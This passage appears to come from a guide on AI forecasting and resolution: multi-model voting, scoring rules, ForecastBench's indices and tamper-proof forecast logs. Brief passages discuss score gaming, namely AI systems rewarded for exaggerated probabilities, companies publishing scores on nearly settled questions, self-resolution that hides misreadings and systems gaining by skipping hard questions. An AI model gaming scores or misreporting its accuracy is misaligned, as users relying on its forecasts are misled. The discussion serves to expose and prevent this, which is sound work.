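An obvious remedy is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Kota (2026) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025 and treating Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers. The models were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. All three received the same set of up to ten web sources for each question.

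Individually, the models answered 81.2% to 82.4% of questions correctly. Answering No every time would have scored 59%. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.4%, only about 12 more correct answers than the best single model.

Voting would have helped much more if the models had made independent mistakes. Three independent resolvers, each right 82% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 91% of the time (0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18). But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong in 77% of cases. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. It did, but the packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models concluded that it had not. On another question, none of the ten sources mentioned that the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live*, so all three models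 answered No, and a fourth model with the same packet would probably have done the same.

FutureSearch's resolver probably has this problem more severely, since its first three agents run the same model. The two with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on about 100. Different instructions therefore added some variety, but perhaps less than a separate model with its own searches would.

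Kota also tried debate. The models answered, read each other's reasoning and answered again, and their majority answer was right only 76.1% of the time. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers. The figures give this little support. The models changed their minds only 88 times, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The majority vote without debate got about 80 more questions right. The debating models were also less accurate on questions where they had agreed from the start (80%, against 88% for unanimous votes in the other test), so most of the gap must have had another cause. The experiment gives no reason to use debate, but it does not show that debate does much harm.

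Agreement between the models was more useful as a warning sign. The table shows the majority vote's results, split at the median confidence of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Correct | Wrong answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| All agree, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

Sending only the split votes to a person would catch 89 of the 203 wrong answers and miss the 114 on which all the models agreed. Sending everything outside the top row would leave about 12 errors among the questions the system decides alone, but a person would have to resolve 53% of the questions. For a log of 300 questions, that is about 34 hours of work at 13 minutes per question.

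These rates may not hold exactly for a company's own questions. The 1,189 questions came from only 703 separate markets, and Kota set the confidence threshold on the same questions used to measure accuracy. The confidence-weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies, which are closest to what a business would ask.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern. GPT-4o resolved 89.3% of a set of Polymarket questions correctly, compared with 98.2% for the answers people propose to UMA. GPT-4o was 99.7% accurate on sports, but it struggled with questions about which of two announcements came first and questions that required counting how often a politician said a phrase at a rally. As Kota points out, every market in that set had more than $100,000 of trading, so there was probably plenty of news about each one.

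### Agreement on disputed markets

Questions that people have already disputed should be the hardest to resolve. Wen and colleagues tested five models with web access on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final outcome through UMA. The models were to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome on 89.6% of the markets, Qwen Max on 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%. These differences amount to a few markets and could easily be chance. GPT-4o agreed on 78.4%, and a version of it designed for search on 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the markets and GPT-4o on 64%, so asking GPT-4o again might produce a different outcome.

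Agreement with UMA is a weaker standard than being right. To agree with UMA on whether Zelenskyy wore a suit, a model would have had to answer No, although several news organisations had called the outfit a suit. Models may also have found traders' arguments or the first proposed answer online, which can indicate how a vote is likely to go. The figures show that a model can usually reproduce UMA's decisions, which would be useful to a Polymarket trader, but anyone who wants to know what happened needs to check the model's answers against the facts.

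Wen and colleagues tested whether four models could predict disputes from the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, so guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and GPT-4o only 40%. A company therefore cannot simply pick out the troublesome questions at the start and assign a person to them. It has to look for signs of trouble when each question resolves.

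These accuracy figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models are better at web research and would probably avoid some of the mistakes, such as missing the sanctions database, but they still could not find a figure that nobody published. Some organisers already handle routine questions without people. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a recurring two-week tournament of about 60 questions, and *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* (2026) states that MiniBench's questions are written and resolved entirely by automated systems.

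### When one system does every job

Because automation is cheap, people may be tempted to have the same AI system write a question, forecast the answer and later decide whether the forecast came true. The log would then contain only the system's judgements of its own work.

A system can gain an advantage by writing questions in a way that suits it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its test of chatbots on recent news, because Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and was one of the models tested. To limit the effect, the researchers had it write from BBC articles rather than invent topics, and gave every model the same questions. This helps when comparing models, but not when a company uses only one system, which might be writing questions it finds easy.

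Letting the forecasting model resolve the question creates a more serious conflict. Suppose the criteria require pumps to be "delivered" by 1 March, and the model takes this to mean handed to a haulier. It forecasts 85% on that reading. On 1 March the pumps are still on a lorry and have not reached the warehouse, but the model resolves the question Yes and the forecast scores well. The log shows no problem, because the same misreading affected both the forecast and the outcome used to check it. A resolver that can see the original forecast and its reasoning is even more likely to repeat the mistake.

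FutureSearch's own test has a mild form of this overlap. Gemini 3 Pro made the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5, and three Gemini 3 Pro agents also gave the first answers on the outcomes. The ranking is probably sound, since most people would expect the newest model to lead, and the human check found only two wrong Yes-or-No answers in 100. But using another company's model to resolve the questions would have easily removed the doubt.

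People who settle bets can have the same conflict of interest when they have money at stake. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a stake in the result. An AI resolver usually has no money at stake, but it can still share the forecaster's blind spots.

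### Dividing the work

The simplest protection is to give each job to a different system. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) instructs its question-writing agent only to construct questions, not to predict, resolve or score them. For a private user, the most important separation is between forecaster and resolver. The resolver should run on another developer's model, do its own searches, and see the question and criteria but not the forecast.

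The user should also choose the resolver before asking for the forecast. Otherwise, someone who dislikes one model's answer can keep trying others until one gives the answer they want. *AI judges scale prediction markets*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, proposes locking the exact model and its instructions into a blockchain when a contract opens. A company can get much of the same benefit by writing the model and instructions into the resolution criteria. Developers retire old models, so the criteria also need to name a replacement.

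Web pages change, as the road safety question showed, so the resolver should save its searches and a dated copy of each page it relied on. The saved copies also shorten any later review, because the reviewer doesn't have to search for the evidence again.

A person should then resolve every question on which the AI resolvers disagree or report low confidence, and every question that any of them marks for annulment. The person should also resolve any question answered No only because the resolvers found no news, if the event would have been too obscure to make the news. The person should decide before seeing the AI systems' answers, to avoid being swayed by them.

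Random audits are also necessary, because errors on which all the models agree will not trigger any of these rules. If the resolvers disagreed as often as FutureSearch's did, they would disagree on about 26 questions in a log of 300. Checking those and another 30 chosen at random from the rest would take about 12 hours, compared with 65 to check all 300. Thirty questions give only a rough error rate. If the auditor finds one mistake among them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. A company that repeats the audit every quarter with the same resolver can combine the results, and after two years it will have checked 240 answers on which the models agreed.

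## Scoring rules and what they reward

After the resolver enters an outcome, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Developers tune AI systems to score well, and users choose systems by their scores, so a rule that gives better scores to exaggerated probabilities will favour systems that exaggerate. This can happen even though a system answering a single request usually has no information about how its forecast will be scored, and so can't exaggerate in response to the rule.

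The worry that forecasters will game their scores is much older than AI forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, pointed out that a weather forecaster often finds it easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He called forecasting for the score "playing the system" and proposed a score that would make it pointless.

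### Two proper rules and an improper one

Let q be the forecast probability and o the outcome (1 or 0). The two most common proper scoring rules are:

- Brier score: (q − o)²
- Logarithmic score: −ln(q) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − q) if it did not

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and lower scores are better for both rules. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and were twice as large as modern ones. The ten rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19, which would now be 0.095. The logarithmic score comes from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of a proper rule to the same paper.

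To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when the report q equals the belief p and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest expected score. A false report raises the expected score by the square of its distance from the belief. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.22 for reporting 60%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

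The logarithmic score also has its lowest expected value at q = p. That expected value is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it.

The absolute error, |q − o|, isn't proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so a report of 0% or 100% always minimizes it. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Anyone who believes less than 50% does best by reporting 0%.

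An example in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die and a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. Under this improper rule, a forecaster who gives a six its true chance of 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) also lists the rule at Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, as improper.

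Absolute error suits forecasts that are a single number, such as next quarter's car deliveries. It rewards a forecaster for reporting the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For a range, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, which for a 90% range is the width of the range plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

Suppose a system forecasts 400,000 to 440,000 cars and the manufacturer delivers 445,000. The penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the miss, or 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000. A forecast of 380,000 to 460,000 would have received a penalty of 80,000. Raising the upper end by one car always adds one point to the penalty but removes 20 if the outcome lies above the range, so it lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 5%. The same reasoning applies at the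 lower end, so the best range has a 5% chance of a miss on each side and a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

### The price of a confident miss

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
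| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence is about a fifth larger than for one made with 90% confidence. Under the logarithmic score, it is twice as large, and at 99.9% confidence it is three times as large as at 90%.

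The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and an AI system says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for that mistake is 0.009², or 0.000081, the same as for saying 50.9% about an event with a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the dam forecast is nearly 90 times as large as for the other. An insurer would prefer the logarithmic score, since relying on the system's forecast would make the insurer underestimate its expected losses tenfold. Metaculus chose logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

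Under the logarithmic score, one wrong forecast made at 100% makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A private user needs a similar limit and should set it before the first forecast.

Proper rules can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 70% chance, where one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. On average, the 51% forecast scores better under the Brier score, but the 90% forecast scores better under the spherical score, another proper rule. A user who picks the rule after seeing the results can therefore sometimes decide which forecaster wins.

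### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that an average Brier score is the sum of separate parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + difficulty

The Brier score can be split into calibration error, discrimination and difficulty. To calculate these, the user groups the forecasts by stated probability and finds how often the event happened in each group. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Difficulty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency, which is the score of someone who forecasts b every time.

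Suppose an AI system has forecast whether 100 orders would arrive on time:

| Forecast | Orders | On time | Frequency | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 | (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.008 (average) | 0.072 (average) |

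Difficulty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186.

The system is overconfident. If the buyer read every 10% as 20% and every 90% as 80%, the calibration error would disappear and the score would improve to 0.178. This would not improve discrimination, because changing the labels does not help to tell late orders from on-time ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistics can always correct poor calibration, at least in principle, but not poor discrimination. The correction depends on the system erring in the same direction on new questions.

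Brier found the same kind of overconfidence in 85 early rain forecasts. When forecasters gave at least an 80% chance of rain, it rained only half the time, and he suggested that they adjust their scale. He added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% and 100%.

Small groups distort the split. If a system correctly gives 50% to ten unrelated events, chance alone will usually move the observed frequency away from 50%, and the calibration error will average 0.25/10 = 0.025. That is three times the error in the table, even though the system is perfectly calibrated. A user with few forecasts should use a few broad groups, though these combine forecasts to which the system gave different probabilities.

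### Why scores on different questions do not compare

Suppose a second system gave each of 100 listed companies a 5% chance of going bankrupt within a year, and five did. Its Brier score is 0.0475, which is better than the first system's 0.186 only because its questions were easier. Its forecasts did not distinguish failing companies from healthy ones, and anyone who knew the base rate could have matched its score.

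Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. *An IRT forecasting model*, which adapts methods from exam marking to forecasting, notes that people's average Brier scores can depend on which events they choose to forecast. An AI company can exploit this, without saying anything false, by publishing a score on questions that were nearly settled.

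In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent systems from choosing which questions to answer by requiring them to answer every one. If a system skipped a question, they filled the gap with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction platforms, and with 50% on questions from data series. They conceded that the crowd's forecast might be too generous to systems that skipped questions, but they didn't want to favour entrants who copied it from the platforms' websites.

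The oldest remedy for unequal difficulty is a skill score, which compares the system with a reference forecast:

Skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

A perfect system gets 1, one that only matches the reference gets 0, and one that does worse than the reference gets a negative score. If the reference is the overall frequency, the system that forecast deliveries scores 1 − 0.186/0.25 = 0.26 and the one that forecast bankruptcies scores 0, which puts them in the right order. Nobody knows the overall frequency beforehand, so last year's would be a fairer reference.

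However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that dividing by the reference's score generally makes a skill score improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. Suppose the reference forecast on a single question is 20% and the forecaster believes 40%. The reference's Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Dividing by these scores gives an error on a No sixteen times the weight of the same error on a Yes, so the forecaster maximizes their expected skill score by reporting 4% instead of 40%. Murphy showed that the distortion becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows, provided the user averages all the Brier scores before dividing. Subtracting the reference's score instead of dividing by it avoids the problem, because a forecaster cannot affect the reference's score.

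Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. The scores of all participants on a question add up to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. With only two forecasters, this is a head-to-head score. If a professional forecasts 90% and a bot 70%, the bot gets −25 if the event happens and +110 if it does not.

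A Peer score depends on the other forecasters, so +10 against hobbyists is a smaller achievement than +10 against professionals. A private user has no other forecasters to compare against, but can easily create a baseline by also putting every question to an ordinary chatbot and tracking the difference in scores.

### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment and the Brier Index

Peer scores need forecasters who answered the same questions, but ForecastBench compares systems released months or years apart. It therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two ways of estimating difficulty. For questions from prediction platforms, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. For questions from data series, a statistical model estimates each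 forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty together, so a question on which good forecasters did badly counts as hard.

In a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Dominus (2026) reports these figures in *The Copier Line* and also tested the adjustment on the benchmark's own data. When the market's error on a question rose by one unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. The adjustment therefore gives overly favorable scores to forecasters who happen to get questions where the market's error was large. This effect was tiny for the superforecasters' set of questions.

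The adjustment also relies on indirect comparisons. GPT-4.5 answered none of the questions the superforecasters had answered in 2024, so the benchmark compared them through other models that had answered some of the same questions as each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls this a serious attempt at a real problem but objects that the comparison is still partly extrapolated. The objection is fair, and only new forecasts from people and AI systems on the same questions can resolve it.

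ForecastBench has published its results since March 2026 as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced an index based on the Brier score because few people have a feel for squared probabilities. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70, which is what someone gets by saying 70% on every event that happens and 30% on every event that does not. The three researchers caution that an index of 70 does not mean 70% of answers were correct. Someone who says 51% on every event that happens and 49% on the rest is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an index of only 51.

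The index was first described as strictly proper, but that claim was withdrawn after readers objected. On a single question, taking the square root of the Brier score leaves the absolute error, which rewards a forecaster for saying 100% whenever they think an event is more likely than not. With ten independent questions, the report with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, and the benchmark uses hundreds. The index also averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so it ranks systems exactly as the average Brier score does. A user who calculated the index for each question and then averaged the results would be ranking systems by absolute error.

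The index can also change when nobody's forecasting has. Adjusted scores can be negative, so ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of its questions before taking a square root. Dominus found that this average rose by 37% for market questions between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on those questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had stayed at −0.0173. Index values are therefore best compared on the same day.

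An index of 50 also isn't the baseline for no skill on market questions, because the benchmark shows entrants a market price. Dominus calculated that a system that copied that price would have scored about 71 in August 2026.

### Annulments that depend on the outcome

If a question might be annulled, the probability with the best expected score can differ from the forecaster's belief, even under a proper scoring rule. Whether it is higher or lower depends on which answer the resolver annuls more often.

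Suppose an event has a 40% chance, and the resolver annuls a quarter of the cases in which it happens but none of the others. Out of 100 such questions, 30 resolve Yes, 60 resolve No and 10 are annulled. The best report under both the Brier and logarithmic scores is then 30/90, or 33%. A forecaster who says 33% averages a Brier score of 0.222, while one who honestly says 40% averages a worse 0.227. If the resolver also annulled a quarter of the No cases, 30 questions would resolve Yes and 45 No, and the best report would return to 40%.

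Annulments do not discourage honest forecasts if questions that would resolve Yes and No are equally likely to be annulled, but a company's own rules may well make one more likely than the other. If a buyer cancels orders that are running late and annuls the question whenever an order is cancelled, most of the annulled questions would have resolved No. The forecast with the best expected score is then higher than the true chance of delivery.

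The most reliable fix is to write criteria that resolve these cases, for example by counting an order cancelled for lateness as a No. If annulment is unavoidable and its rate is known, the user can correct the forecast for it. In the example, 33% means odds of 1 to 2. Dividing those odds by 0.75, the share of Yes cases that are not annulled, gives 2 to 3, or 40%.

Questions that can end early cause a related problem on platforms that average a forecaster's score over time. Suppose a question is open for two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first day, which would resolve the question Yes and close it. Otherwise, the question resolves No after the second day. If the platform averages over the days the question was open, the first day's forecast counts fully after a Yes but half after a No. The first-day forecast with the best expected score is then 0.2/(0.2 +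 0.4), or 33%, instead of the true 20%.

Metaculus fixes this by averaging scores over the question's scheduled life, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. A forecaster who correctly predicted an early event may be annoyed by a small score, but each day keeps the weight it had when the question opened.

### Errors by the resolver

Resolver errors pull the forecast with the best expected score towards 50%. If the resolver flips 2% of answers at random, an event that a forecaster believes is 99% likely will be logged as a Yes with probability 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 97%. Forecasting 97% therefore gets a better expected score than forecasting 99%.

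The incentive to misreport is weak under the Brier score, where honestly reporting a 99% belief worsens the expected score by about 0.0004 per question. The difference is about 0.013 under the logarithmic score, or about 0.044 for a 99.9% belief. The effect on the record may matter more. With these resolution errors, an AI system whose 99% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will seem to be right only 97% of the time, so its user may conclude that it is overconfident and start to discount its forecasts. The check on FutureSearch's resolver suggested an overall error rate of about 5%, so a distortion of this size is realistic.

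If the user knows the flip rate e from an audit, and it is the same for Yes and No answers, they can correct the scores. Let S be the score on the recorded answer and S′ the score the forecast would have had on the opposite answer. The corrected score is:

((1 − e)S − eS′) / (1 − 2e)

The true score is S when the record is right and S′ when it is wrong. Averaged over the resolver's errors, the S′ terms cancel, leaving the true score. With an error rate of e = 2%, a 99% forecast gets about 1.0005 if the log records a No and −0.020 if it records a Yes. The negative score offsets the penalties for answers wrongly recorded as No. The correction is too noisy for single questions and makes sense only for averages.

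The better fix is to find the errors. Errors do the most damage to a score in confident forecasts that missed, but checking only those leaves in place the errors that helped the system, so the revised score will be too good. The user should also check some confident forecasts that apparently came true. Limits on extreme probabilities, such as Metaculus' 99.9%, reduce the harm from errors that nobody finds.

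### Prizes for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty if forecasters care about their expected score, but a forecaster who wants to finish first can gain by exaggerating. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

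This happens in real competitions. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on American college basketball run by the data science platform Kaggle, modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, who won prizes. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus' tournaments of the time created the same incentive and also gave forecasters a reason not to share information with rivals.

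No rule that picks a winner from the forecasts and outcomes without any randomness can make honesty strictly the best choice. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by pointing out that such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities. Some changes to a forecast must therefore leave the winner unchanged. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins with probability:

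1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score here is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If the forecaster who believes 80% reports 80% and the rival reports 90%, the forecaster's chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, an average of 50.5% when weighted by the 80% belief. Reporting 95% instead would lower the average to 49.4%. Honest reporting gives the better chance, but the result is still close to a coin toss. With 100 entrants, the best forecaster would have at most a 2% chance of winning, however many questions the contest included.

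For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy only if entrants believe that the questions are unrelated, and many questions about politics or markets are related. The method also cannot use the logarithmic score, because that score's penalties have no upper limit.

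Metaculus divides tournament prize money among forecasters instead of awarding it by lottery. Since March 2024, each forecaster's share of the prize pool has been proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and forecasters with a negative total receive nothing. Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when the number of independent questions is large enough.

The number of questions has to be large, because squaring the total score rewards luck as well as skill. Suppose a forecaster gains 5 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Over 50 questions, skill contributes 62,500 to the expected square of the total and random variation contributes 125,000, so a bolder forecast that adds variation can still raise the expected reward. Over 1,000 questions, skill contributes 25 million and random variation 2.5 million. A forecaster with no edge gains only from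 variation, however many questions there are.

A company can set up the same contest by accident. If it tries ten AI systems on 50 questions and signs a contract with the top scorer, it favours systems that made bold forecasts and were lucky. It can reduce this effect by retesting the top two or three on new questions and scoring them on those alone.

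## What a forecast log must record

An average Brier score covers only logged forecasts. If a buyer forgets to log a forecast that went badly, the score will be too good even if the arithmetic is right. A log is evidence of accuracy only if it contains every forecast, entered before anyone knew the outcome, under criteria that nobody can change unnoticed.

### A sample entry

Suppose the buyer of the 500 pumps asks an AI system for a forecast on 1 February 2027. The supplier delivers 480 pumps on 26 February and the other 20 two hours after the deadline. By mid-March the entry might look like this:

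| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 37 |
| Question and criteria | "Will the supplier deliver all 500 pumps in order 1182 by 17:00 UTC on 1 March 2027?", followed by the full criteria, version 1 |
| Time stamp | 1 February 2027, 09:14 UTC |
| Forecast | 70% |
| System | Model A, release of 12 January 2027; prompt version 3; web search on |
| Sources seen | Saved copies of two emails from the supplier and 11 web pages |
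| Reference forecast | 90%, because 36 of the supplier's last 40 orders came on time; no market price exists |
| Decision | Whether to hire spare pumps, by 10 February |
| Revisions | 27 February, 10:02 UTC: 40%, after the supplier moved the last 20 pumps to the afternoon of 1 March |
| Resolution | No, entered by the finance director on 9 March; copy of the goods-received log attached |
| Score | Brier score 0.49 for the first forecast, 0.16 for the revision, 0.81 for the reference forecast |

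The version number matters because a small edit to the question can change the score of an earlier forecast. Suppose the buyer realises on 27 February that 480 pumps are enough to start assembly, and lowers the threshold to 480. The question now resolves Yes instead of No, and the score for the first forecast improves from 0.49 to 0.09. The log should keep version 1 and score that forecast against it.

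The log also needs the model's exact release and the prompt version, since an average over two different systems doesn't accurately describe either one. Saving the whole text the system received is safest. In the ForecastBench paper, Karger and colleagues print a sample record for a question on whether the Cavendish variety will fall below half of the world's banana exports before 2035. The record gives Metaculus as the source, but its introduction for forecasters attributes the predictions to Manifold. The error probably did no harm, but readers can spot it only because the record includes that text.

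Saving the sources helps prevent unfair criticism of the system. In March everyone will know that the supplier's lorry broke down, and 70% will seem obviously too high. A reviewer who can see the two emails and 11 pages can judge the forecast by what anyone could have known on 1 February.

### Leaving out two forecasts of ten

Suppose a company has logged ten delivery forecasts. The reference forecast is 70% every time, the supplier's past record.

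| Order | AI forecast | On time? | AI Brier score | Reference Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 90% | No | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 90% | No | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.09 |
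| Average | | | 0.229 | 0.210 |

The AI system did slightly worse than the reference forecast, so the company would have done better to ignore it. If someone removes orders 6 and 9, the system's average falls to 0.084 and the reference's to 0.140, so the system appears to have 40% less error. Scoring both on the same eight orders does not correct this, because the choice of orders favours the system.

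This can happen without dishonesty. The buyer might drop order 6 because a flood closed the road, "which no one could have predicted", and order 9 because the system was still using an old prompt. Both reasons sound fair, but people seldom look for such reasons when a forecast succeeds.

Omitting a few forecasts can distort the score of a longer log too, because a good forecaster's Brier score comes mostly from a few confident misses. A perfectly calibrated system that gives a hundred events a 90% probability each will on average miss ten times and score 0.09. If the log left out five of those misses, the score would be 0.052.

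### Rules that the owner cannot bend afterwards

The main rule is that nobody deletes or overwrites an entry. If the buyer mistypes 70% as 7%, the correction goes on a new line with its own time stamp and a reason. If a question turns out to be unanswerable, the resolver marks it as annulled and leaves it in the log, so that readers can count the annulments.

Every request counts as an entry, including those whose answers the user didn't like. Someone who asks the same question five times and logs only the answer that seems most sensible is recording their own judgement along with the system's. A user who wants to combine five runs should log all five and choose how to combine them, such as by taking the median, before seeing the answers.

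Sometimes the system gives no answer because it timed out or refused. The user needs a fixed policy for scoring these blanks, because otherwise a system that fails on hard questions will gain from failing. Scoring blanks as 50% forecasts removes that advantage, since the system could always have answered 50%. If the user falls back on the base rate whenever the system gives no answer, scoring the blank at the base rate better reflects the forecast the user relied on, but it lets the system improve its score by skipping questions where its own forecast is likely to be worse than the base rate.

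Revisions need a policy too. The pump forecast was 70% for the first 26 days of February and 40% for the last two. Three ways of scoring it give very different results:

- The first forecast alone scores 0.49.
- The last forecast alone scores 0.16.
- The average over the 28 days is 0.466.

Scoring only the last forecast would make the system look better than someone who always says 50%, but that forecast came 17 days after the buyer's deadline for hiring spare pumps. The fairest score for a user who acts once is that of the forecast in force on the day of the decision. A daily average is better for a user who watches the forecast continuously, and Metaculus also averages over time. Whichever score the user reports, the log should keep the superseded forecasts and their scores, because they show how early the system predicted trouble.

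A log can also mislead while many questions are still open. A question about whether goods will arrive by the end of the month can resolve Yes as soon as they arrive, but No only at the deadline. Every such question resolved by mid-month will be a Yes, so a system that forecasts 95% for everything will score very well. Each report from the log should state how many questions are open and how many are overdue.

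### Proving the date

A time stamp typed by the log's owner proves little to anyone else. The simplest remedy is for the owner to send each entry, as soon as it is written, to a third party such as an auditor, whose copy then shows the date and wording. If the forecasts are confidential, the owner can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, which proves the date without revealing the text.

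A hash function is a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the most common, always gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find another file with the same string. The owner can use it like this:

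1. Save the entry as a file and add a line of random characters.
2. Run the file through SHA-256 with a free program.
3. Publish the 64 characters somewhere that records the date and that the owner cannot edit.
4. Keep the file unchanged until the question resolves.
5. Show the file to whoever wants to check. They run the same program and compare the result with the published string.

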